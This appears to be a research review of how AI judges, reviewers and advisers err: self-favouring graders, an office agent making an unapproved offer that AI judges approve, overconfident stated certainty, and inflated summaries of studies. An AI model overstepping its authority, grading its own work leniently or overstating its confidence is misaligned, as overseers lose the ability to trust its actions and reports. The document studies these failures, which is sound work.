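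In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real difference between the numbers but misread what it meant, so bad arithmetic wasn't the main problem. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the accounts gave $35.0 billion for total current assets. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the shortened accounts didn't list. The checklist may have encouraged this mistake, since it gave simplified sums without a warning that some items might be missing. These models are several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but a model told to look for errors could still treat missing information as an error.

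Newer models did much better in Farrag's study, in which six of them reviewed short programs, some correct and some with planted bugs. When Farrag asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When he also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

Along with the extra false alarms, the reviewers produced evidence and fixes that developers can test. One reviewer rejected a program meant to find the largest number that divides two others. It showed that, given 35 and 21, the program soon gets stuck calling itself with the same pair of numbers. A developer can confirm this by running the program on 35 and 21, without having to trust the reviewer. It therefore makes sense to ask an AI reviewer for both a verdict and an input that makes the code fail. When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program,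 the fix they proposed passed the tests 93% of the time.

Reviewers did far worse on errors that tests had already missed. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. By the researchers' corrected labels, 55 were wrong. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smallest, Haiku, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high effort. Across all models and settings, reviewers caught 41% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones.

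A reviewer may have been right to accept 32 of these 55 patches, because the original problem may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Still, the contrast with Farrag's results is what one would expect if tests remove the obvious errors first. A team that adds an AI reviewer after its tests should measure the reviewer's catch rate on code that has passed those tests, because the rate for planted bugs will be much higher.

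### Judging without a written standard

Many tasks have no tests, so the judge has to decide what good work looks like. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference it makes when people write the standard down. In the benchmark, an AI agent spends a simulated day in an office job, with other AI models playing its coworkers. The 100 tasks have an average of five or six checks each. People reviewed the checks, and the agent fails the day if it misses any of them.

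An AI judge given these checks agreed closely with human reviewers. On 150 workdays where two reviewers reached the same verdict on every check, the judge's overall verdict matched theirs 94.7% of the time. In the other eight cases, the judge passed a day that the reviewers had failed.

The researchers then had five models read 446 workdays without the checks and judge whether the agent had handled each one well. The table compares their answers with the verdicts based on the checks and includes *d*′, the measure of discernment also used for the tutors. The last column shows how the catch rate changed when a judge was reading its own model's work, allowing for how the other judges rated the same days.

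| Judge without the checks | Failed days caught | Good days rejected | *d*′ | Change for its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 69% | 30% | 1.0 | −33 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% | 0.8 | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | −25 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% | 0.6 | −24 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% | 1.1 | +7 points (could be chance) |

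Four of the five models missed most of the failed days. Astra caught far more than the others, but mainly because it rejected more days of every kind. It was no better than Gemini or Fable at telling good days from bad, as measured by *d*′.

Three of the judges were clearly more lenient towards their own model. A model that treats an action as acceptable when doing a task will probably also accept it when grading the task, which is a good reason to use a judge from a different company. The written checks may also help. When the benchmark's usual judge used them, it showed no sign of favouring its own model, although that test covered only two agents.

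The judges often saw the mistake and approved of it. In one task, the agent played a television programming director whose schedule change had displaced an advertiser's show. The agent offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed, although the contract in the agent's files made clear that the offer needed approval. The judges read the two failed attempts 30 times in total and said every time that the agent had done well. In 19 of those readings, they described the offer and defended it. Fable wrote that "the slot is hers to schedule".

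For lapses that the AI judges did not mark down but human reviewers thought fair to mark down, the judge's explanation approved of the act in 39% of cases and did not mention it in 47%. In the other 14%, it identified the problem but excused it. Excusing a lapse can be reasonable, since a day with one lapse may still have gone well overall. Approving of it is worse, because it means the judge lacks information about who is allowed to decide what. Someone in the organisation has to write those rules down before an AI judge can check whether they were followed.

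### Where people and models make different mistakes

If a second model tends to share the first one's blind spots, people may still have something to add. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions ranged from factual searches to whether a household robot should carry out a risky task. Three people answered each question without AI help. The researchers took the most common answer as the human one and compared it mainly with the answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model.

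"Opportunity" here means the share of questions that the humans got right and the model got wrong, and "risk" means the share that the humans got wrong and the model got right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The model alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. Someone who always preferred the human answer would correct the model on 12.7% of them and spoil its right answer on 15.5%:

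65.3% + 12.7% − 15.5% = 62.5%

Someone who always knew which of the two answers to believe would gain the 12.7% without the loss and reach 78.0% accuracy. Exactly one of the two answers was right on 28.2% of the questions, and a person has to pick correctly on more than 55% of those to do better than the model alone. Choosing by coin toss would give about 63.9% accuracy overall.

A checker that makes different mistakes from the model can be more useful than one that makes fewer mistakes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, even though Gemini was more accurate than they were overall. The correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Gemini's and Sonnet's, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical.

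The balance between opportunity and risk depended heavily on the subject. The next table covers the questions that the researchers kept aside for testing.

| Questions | Model right | Humans right | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching (240) | 81% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 73% | 71% | 11% | 13% |
| Bias and fairness (58) | 84% | 38% | 7% | 53% |

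On factual and cultural questions, people and the model were about equally accurate and could often have corrected each other. The questions on bias drew on laws and medical sources about treating groups of people differently. On these, preferring the human answer would have replaced about eight right answers with wrong ones for each error it corrected, though the exact ratio is uncertain with only 58 questions. The participants were paid online raters who weren't selected for expertise, so lawyers or doctors might have done much better on these questions.

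### What AI help did to the human answers

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI help would make people better at correcting the model. In one method, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's list of answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But raters did much worse with help on the questions that the model got wrong. Their accuracy on these was 20.6% with Sonnet's list, compared with 36.7% without help, and 21.8% with Gemini's questions, compared with 36.2%. On the questions that the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's list and 11.5 points with Gemini's questions.

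The raters' answers became more like the model's. With the list, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect chooser could have reached only about 72%. The smaller questions were meant to keep people thinking, but Gemini filled in 96% of them on the cultural questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

The researchers ran these conditions as separate studies and didn't randomise raters between them, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. On the factual questions, the list lowered accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because the assistant couldn't search the web while the model in the main comparison could. On the bias questions, where raters did badly alone, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points. People who know little about a question benefit most from a model's help, but they are also harmed most when it is wrong.

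### Choosing between the two automatically

Software could also decide, question by question, whether to use the human's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried several rules, including choosing the more confident answer, using the human's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and using both confidence scores to predict who was right. They tested these on 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, and human and AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than if they had used whichever source was more accurate overall for every question.

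Using whichever source was more consistent with itself raised accuracy over Sonnet alone by 4.6 points on the factual questions and by 1.5 points on the cultural ones. It lowered accuracy on the bias questions by 5.2 points, or only three questions.

Confidence was too weak a guide for these rules to work well. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. A low score also didn't always mean that people would do better. Among questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed and either Sonnet or the humans were right, the humans were right on 33 of 50 cultural questions but only 11 of 28 reasoning problems.

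A more specific clue, the number of statements Sonnet marked as true, worked better. Each cultural question listed several statements to mark as true or false. Among the questions that only one side got entirely right, the humans were right on 96 of the 119 where Sonnet marked more than one statement as true, and Sonnet was right on 133 of the 153 where it marked exactly one. The clue worked because 93% of these questions had exactly one true statement, so it wouldn't help on a different kind of question. Finding such a clue takes someone who knows how the questions work and where the model tends to make mistakes.

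Where a reliable source exists, a person can answer without AI help, compare their answers with the model's, and look up only the questions where the two differ. In this study, they would have had to look up between 28% and 50% of the questions, depending on how often the person and the model gave different wrong answers. If the source was always right, accuracy would have reached at least 78%, and the only remaining errors would have been on questions where both gave the same wrong answer.

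## Are language models' judgements more extreme than people's?

Language models give more extreme judgements than people on some questions, but the size of the difference depends on the model, the question and how "extreme" is defined. Most of these questions have no known correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of a group of people, who may also be wrong.

### Three meanings of "extreme"

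Suppose people and models rate how acceptable it is to read a partner's messages, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). "The model is more extreme" could mean that its average rating is further from the midpoint of 4 than people's average, or that it uses 1 and 7 more often. It could also mean lost variety, where the model's repeated answers differ less than different people's answers do.

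Each of these can be true without the others. In this invented example, five people give one rating each and three models give five ratings each.

| Rater | Ratings | Average | Ratings of 1 or 7 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Model A | 1, 2, 2, 2, 6 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 3, 3, 7 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Model C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

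The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their own average. Model A's average is further from the midpoint than the people's, but it uses the ends of the scale no more often than they do, and its ratings vary slightly more. Model B uses the ends three times as often as the people do, but its average is the same as theirs. Model C differs from the people only in that its ratings don't vary. It always gives the people's average, so nobody would call any single answer extreme, but five users would all get the same opinion instead of the five different ones they would have heard from five friends.

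The loss of variety in a model's answers matters when one model advises many people, or when a user asks it the same question several times and mistakes the agreement for independent support. It doesn't make the model more rigid than a single person, who will usually give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

### One remark, rated 1,680 times

Real models can also be extreme in one sense but not another. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a Person X who says the man is more likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each rated this remark 840 times, on four seven-point scales for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. The researchers compared the ratings with those of 348 people from a study published in 2019.

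| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.29 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
| Gave the lowest rating on all four scales | 10.6% | 0% | 96.3% |
| Standard deviation | 1.49 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Claude was more extreme than people in all three senses. GPT-4o's ratings were lower on average than people's and varied much less, but it never gave the lowest rating on all four scales, whereas about one person in ten did. Claude's results alone could therefore mislead readers about how often language models give the lowest ratings.

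A pilot study with 199 people and 210 answers from each model makes GPT-4o even harder to classify. Its mean rating was harsher than people's (1.81 against 2.28, where lower is harsher), but its median, the middle rating when all are put in order, was milder (2.00 against 1.75). A minority of people who didn't mind the remark pulled the human mean up.

The two models also differed when told they had money to give to Person X. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who had made the remark and 15 cents to one who had said that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave 14 cents to the first and 15 to the second. When the remark was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, people judged it less harshly than when it was about doctors, and for construction workers their ratings weren't significantly below neutral. Both models still rated it well below neutral for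 all three jobs.

An extreme rating isn't necessarily a mistaken one. Vitali and Banaji treat Person X's remark as statistically sound, because men are more likely to hold the job in the first place. Whether it is sound depends on how often nurses perform surgery. Let *p* be the chance that someone is a doctor rather than a nurse before we know about the surgery, and let *d* and *n* be the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

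chance of being a doctor, given surgery = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*n*)

In a separate study in the same paper, both models set *n* to zero in at least 99% of their answers. When *n* is zero, the formula gives 100% whatever the value of *p*, so a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People tended to set *n* above zero, allowing that some nurses perform surgery, in which case the person's sex still makes a difference.

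The models' own estimates therefore justified a low rating for accuracy. But those estimates don't explain why Claude also gave the remark the lowest possible rating for intelligence, or why GPT-4o, which made the same assumption about nurses, gave milder ratings.

Vitali and Banaji call the models hypocritical because they used sex as evidence themselves in a similar problem about pilots and flight attendants. When told that a man had spoken to air traffic control, Claude put the chance that he was the pilot at 99% on average, compared with 95% for a woman. People's averages were much further apart, at 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. The models' probabilities were also closer to certainty than people's, so their extremity wasn't limited to moral ratings.

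The 840 answers measure Claude's verdict on one remark very precisely, but they can't show how often its verdicts on other subjects are extreme. The human ratings are also several years older than the models', and people's attitudes may have changed since.

### Advice that favours doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models on a broader set of moral questions in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In four studies, they asked models either to advise someone facing a dilemma or to answer as a person would. Most of the dilemmas were about whether to act, so the results show how far models' choices differ from people's, rather than how far ratings lie from a midpoint.

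In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or to report unethical practices at work, set the good an action would do against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group.

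On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, and Cheung and colleagues interpret the results as a stronger form of this omission bias in the models. Dolan reports that the models leaned towards inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain their preference for inaction.

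On the other nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one thinks people should sacrifice. A model also gives up nothing by recommending a sacrifice, while the participants could at least imagine having to make it.

The second study, with 474 people, tested whether the models' advice changed when the question was reworded. Suppose someone has discovered a colleague's fraud and asks, "Should I report it?" A model that favours inaction will say no. If the person instead asks, "Should I keep quiet?", the same model should say yes. But most of the models tended to answer "no" to both kinds of question, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. People didn't show this tendency, and neither did GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

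Asking both ways separates the two biases. If a model recommends reporting the fraud in 10% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second, the 40-point difference comes from its bias towards answering "no". The average, 30%, is a fairer estimate of how often the model favours reporting, because "no" means inaction in one version and action in the other. Someone who asked only "Should I report it?" would think the model far more cautious than it is.

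The third study, with another 491 people, used everyday dilemmas instead of grave ones, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again favoured inaction and the answer "no", which makes it less likely that the results came from a few unusual scenarios.

In the fourth study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. One had only been through pretraining, one had also been tuned as a chatbot, and a third, called Centaur, had been tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. A pretrained model might seem unbiased just because it follows instructions badly, but Centaur had been tuned to answer such questions and didn't show the biases either. The comparison therefore points to chatbot training in particular, at least for this family of models. (*OMIT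 the Action* (2026), a newer benchmark, builds on these findings.)

### Models that stand in for survey respondents

A model can also exaggerate when it describes what other people think. Some researchers and companies use models in place of survey respondents, because a simulated survey takes minutes and costs little. They give the model a profile, such as that of a 45-year-old man who is a strong Republican, and ask it to answer as that person would. Bisbee and colleagues warned in 2024 that these answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, both in the population and within its groups.

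Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real US respondents and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The table covers a survey with 14 questions on five topics, including climate, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

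| Compared with real respondents | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The simulated parties were further apart than the real ones, and members of the same simulated party agreed with each other more than real members did. Real people often hold a mixture of views, so knowing someone's opinion on climate policy helps little in predicting their opinion on veterans' care. The simulated respondents took their party's position on both.

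GPT-6.1-Sol did worst on every measure, but it answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, while the other two models answered them one at a time. Seeing the questions together may have made its answers more alike, so the table doesn't show that the most capable model is the worst at this task.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found similar caricatures in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. They used one survey of US attitudes and another of values in 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as political outlook explained. Political outlook explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but between 60% and 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, it explained about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in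 the models. Larger models were no better than small ones.

Those are the most extreme cases. The typical exaggeration on the US survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, and small samples may account for some of that. The models' figures came from about 100 simulated respondents per question, and the human figures from thousands of real people. If 100 people in seven groups answered at random, group membership would still appear to explain about 6% of the variation, since the expected share is (7 − 1)/(100 − 1). Chance on this scale can't explain a gap between 1.5% and 67%, however. Bang and colleagues also found that the exaggeration was far larger than the differences between real samples of equal size.

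The exaggeration can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues considered a team that wants to know which group feels most strongly about an issue. Depending on the survey and model, the simulated answers would have led the team to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. The models were also no better at predicting an individual's answer than a simple lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. On the survey of world values, the models' single answers were right 14 to 22 percentage points less often than the table's.

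Trying to make a model's answers more varied can add the wrong kind of variety. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's word choices more random), telling the model to avoid stereotypes, and inventing a life story for each simulated respondent. These methods weakened the link between unrelated opinions, but mostly by making each simulated person inconsistent. Real respondents mostly gave the same answers ten days later, while Qwen was only 33% to 59% as consistent as they were. When the researchers forced Qwen to answer more consistently, the improvement disappeared.

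Their own method gives each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and particular topics on which they depart from the party line, so that people in the same party differ in lasting ways. It then adjusts the totals to match real survey results for each party. With Qwen, this brought the correlation between unrelated opinions down to 1.10 times the human level, and the simulated people were 95% as consistent as real ones. The improvement was only partial with GPT-6.1-Sol, and the method still needs some real survey results.

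### How much depends on the wording?

If a model's verdict changes when someone relabels the options, it may be a mistake to treat it as the model's judgement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, make this objection to a study by Takemoto, who had concluded that models lean towards more uncompromising decisions than people. Takemoto used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another.

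Oh and Demberg repeated the study with a small model, Llama 2 7B, and got nearly the same results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose (B) almost every time it gave a usable answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

If the model was just picking a label, it shouldn't have appeared to have moral preferences. It did because of a flaw in how Takemoto generated the dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, the option that saved more people was Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. When one group consisted of pets, the option that saved them was also usually Case 1. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives and to favour pets over humans.

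Oh and Demberg corrected the flaw and gave several models each dilemma in 16 formats, which varied details such as punctuation, labels and the order of the options. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The smaller models did so for 1.3% or less.

Requiring agreement across all 16 formats is a strict test, because a single change counts as failure. Changing one detail at a time while keeping the "Case" labels altered an average of 16% of the 70B model's choices. Some preferences were much steadier than others. When two groups differed only in size, the model's choices changed in about 22% of comparisons, and nearly half of those changes came from one format that listed Case 2 before Case 1. Without that format, the average was about 14%. When the groups differed only in gender, choices changed in 70% of comparisons.

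The model could handle the task when the answer was clear. Asked whether to kill or spare a group of people, it chose to spare them 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Its answers became unstable when moral considerations conflicted, which is when people are most likely to want advice. Larger models may do better. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covered 52 models and found that proprietary and larger open models came relatively close to people's preferences, although updates didn't always bring them closer.

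A forced choice between two options can also make a model look more extreme than people when its average view is the same but its answers vary less. Suppose people rate how strongly they favour inaction from 0 to 100, and their ratings form a bell curve with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 20. If they had to choose between acting and not acting, about 60% would choose not to act. A model with the same average but a standard deviation of 2 would choose inaction about 99% of the time.

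In Chen and colleagues' study, models matched a real survey more closely when they gave a probability for every possible answer than when they gave a single answer for each simulated American. The overall results differed from the survey by 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities and by 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers, on a measure where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. A forced choice can also hide differences between models. When Vitali and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Claude whether the man or the woman was more likely to be a doctor, both said "equally likely" all 840 times, compared with 79% of people. Only the seven-point scales showed that Claude judged Person X more harshly.

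The objection most weakens claims about what a model "values" that rest on one wording of a forced choice, including Takemoto's. It is less of a problem for Cheung and colleagues' finding of omission bias, which appeared across rewordings, in different sets of dilemmas and in several models, though a forced choice may have exaggerated its size. Lost variety alone would make a model favour action in some dilemmas and inaction in others, depending on which way it leaned, but these models kept favouring inaction. Their tendency to answer "no" is itself an effect of wording, so the objection supports that finding.

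Claude's ratings also stayed harsh when Vitali and Banaji varied the trials. In half the trials, Person X said the woman was less likely to be a doctor, instead of saying the man was more likely. Claude's median rating was 1 with either wording. GPT-4o's fell from 2.25 to 2.00, still well below the human median of 3.25. However, the researchers always asked for numbers in a fixed format, so Claude might have sounded more moderate in ordinary conversation.

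The best-supported finding is that models caricature social groups. This appeared in several surveys and model families. Chen and colleagues found it both when models gave single answers and when they gave probabilities, although asking for probabilities made the overall totals much more accurate. A simulated survey can therefore get the national result nearly right and still be badly wrong about which groups hold which opinions.

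These are also the only findings here that include recent models, since Bang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models tested by Cheung and colleagues and by Vitali and Banaji, so the omission bias and the 96.3% figure come from older systems. The evidence for the objection, from Oh and Demberg, is just as old, and current models may be less sensitive to labels.

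## Do models overstate findings and escalate conflicts in expert work?

Language models often overstate a study's findings and express more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In simulated crises, they readily threaten to use nuclear weapons but seldom choose all-out nuclear war. Overstatement is easier to measure in science than in the moral questions of the previous section, because researchers can compare a summary with the original study, and a model's stated confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Crisis simulations have no right answers, and many have no human players to compare the models with.

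### Summaries that go beyond the study

Suppose researchers report that, in an eight-week trial, 84 night-shift nurses felt less sleepy driving home if they first napped for 20 minutes. A model summarises the study as "Short naps make driving safer for shift workers." This reasonable-sounding summary extends the finding from night-shift nurses to all shift workers, and from feeling less sleepy to driving more safely. If the model adds that employers should provide nap rooms, it also turns a result into advice.

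In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models' summaries state broader conclusions than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries that 10 models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They coded a conclusion as general if it described a whole category without a number or a word such as "some", reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Their standard was the original text, so they didn't judge whether the evidence would have supported a broader claim.

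Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 more | 4 more |
| DeepSeek | 26 more | 67 more |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 more | 60 more |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 more | 73 more |

The last three models did worst in the study, at 26 to 73 percentage points above the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5, which received only the plain request, were 20 and 21 points above. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies backfired for every model in the table except Claude, and overall roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change that setting.

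People exaggerate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise medical articles for other experts. The experts' summaries were about as likely as the articles themselves to contain general conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same 100 articles, the odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. The difference in percentages is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a general conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. The comparison left out Claude, and a university press office might have exaggerated more than the experts did.

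The coding rules make these rates look more alarming than they are. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as overgeneralising, although it would mislead few readers. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a general conclusion matched the number that moved from past to present tense, whatever the instruction, so a change of tense was apparently enough to be counted.

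Other changes could affect a patient. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A diabetes specialist would object to "safe", because 26 weeks is too short to reveal slow harms. They would also know that beating a placebo doesn't show a drug is as good as existing treatments.

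A newer study suggests that models interpret research conclusions more broadly than specialists do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 one-sentence research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For unhedged statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.5 higher.

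The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. 6% of people chose the flat statement that the treatment "is" effective, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek, like most people, usually preferred "this study suggests". Both models date from 2025, and rating sentences is a different task from summarising papers, so these results don't show how often current models overgeneralise.

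A claim can become broader as it passes from one reader to the next. A researcher writes "statins reduce risk" and expects colleagues to know the limits. A model may drop the limits that the researcher did write down, and a lay reader may then take the claim more broadly than the researcher meant it. Anyone can catch some of these overstatements by checking the summary against the abstract for who took part, what the researchers measured and for how long, and what they compared it with, but it takes expertise to know which missing limits matter.

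### Too sure, especially when unsure

An answer can also go too far by sounding too certain. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models and a large group of people yes-or-no reasoning questions. Software had generated the questions, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, but all five models overestimated their accuracy, by 20 points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5).

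When people were completely sure of an answer, they were right 81% of the time, much like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For every 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's and o1's fell by about 25. At that rate, a model that was right 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence would be right only about 55% of the time at 90% confidence, compared with about 76% for people. A small sign of doubt from one of these models therefore deserved far more attention than the same sign from a person.

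In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence by more. Their overconfidence doubled, from about 4 points to 8, when they saw only the model's answer, and nearly tripled, to about 12, when they also saw its stated confidence. The increase came from people who had been unsure at first. Overconfidence matters little when someone only has to pick an answer, but it can lose them money if they are deciding how much to stake on it.

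Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they averaged 88% confidence but 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true chance came from official life tables. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence against a true chance of 54.2%. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence against a true chance of 52.8%.

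ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among Google's most recent models. One volunteer is a thin basis for comparing models with people, and the Brier score rewards knowing the answers as well as knowing one's limits. Still, it shows that a newer model isn't always a better judge of itself.

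In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were correct. Its confidence was between 90% and 100% on nearly every answer, so it gave users little help in finding the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

The gap was much wider in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures (statements not yet proved or disproved) that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the forecasts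 were poor. Their Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.351, while a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09.

Some of the gap comes from how the list was made. Any forecaster, including a mathematician, who makes errors in both directions and then keeps only the problems that look easy will mostly keep those they were too optimistic about. The forecasts were also useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

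Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from another statement, which still needs proof. The model put its chance of success on one problem at 90%, but its approach ended in a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. A specialist can often tell whether the remaining statement is easier than the original or just as hard in a different form, but someone outside the field sees pages of correct work and a claim that only one step is left.

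Specialists in other subjects have a similar advantage because they know what it would take to be sure. A doctor may not yet know the diagnosis, but knows that the symptoms fit several conditions and that only a blood test can tell them apart. If a chatbot gives one diagnosis with 98% confidence without the test, the doctor can tell that this confidence is too high.

### Nuclear threats, nuclear strikes and all-out war

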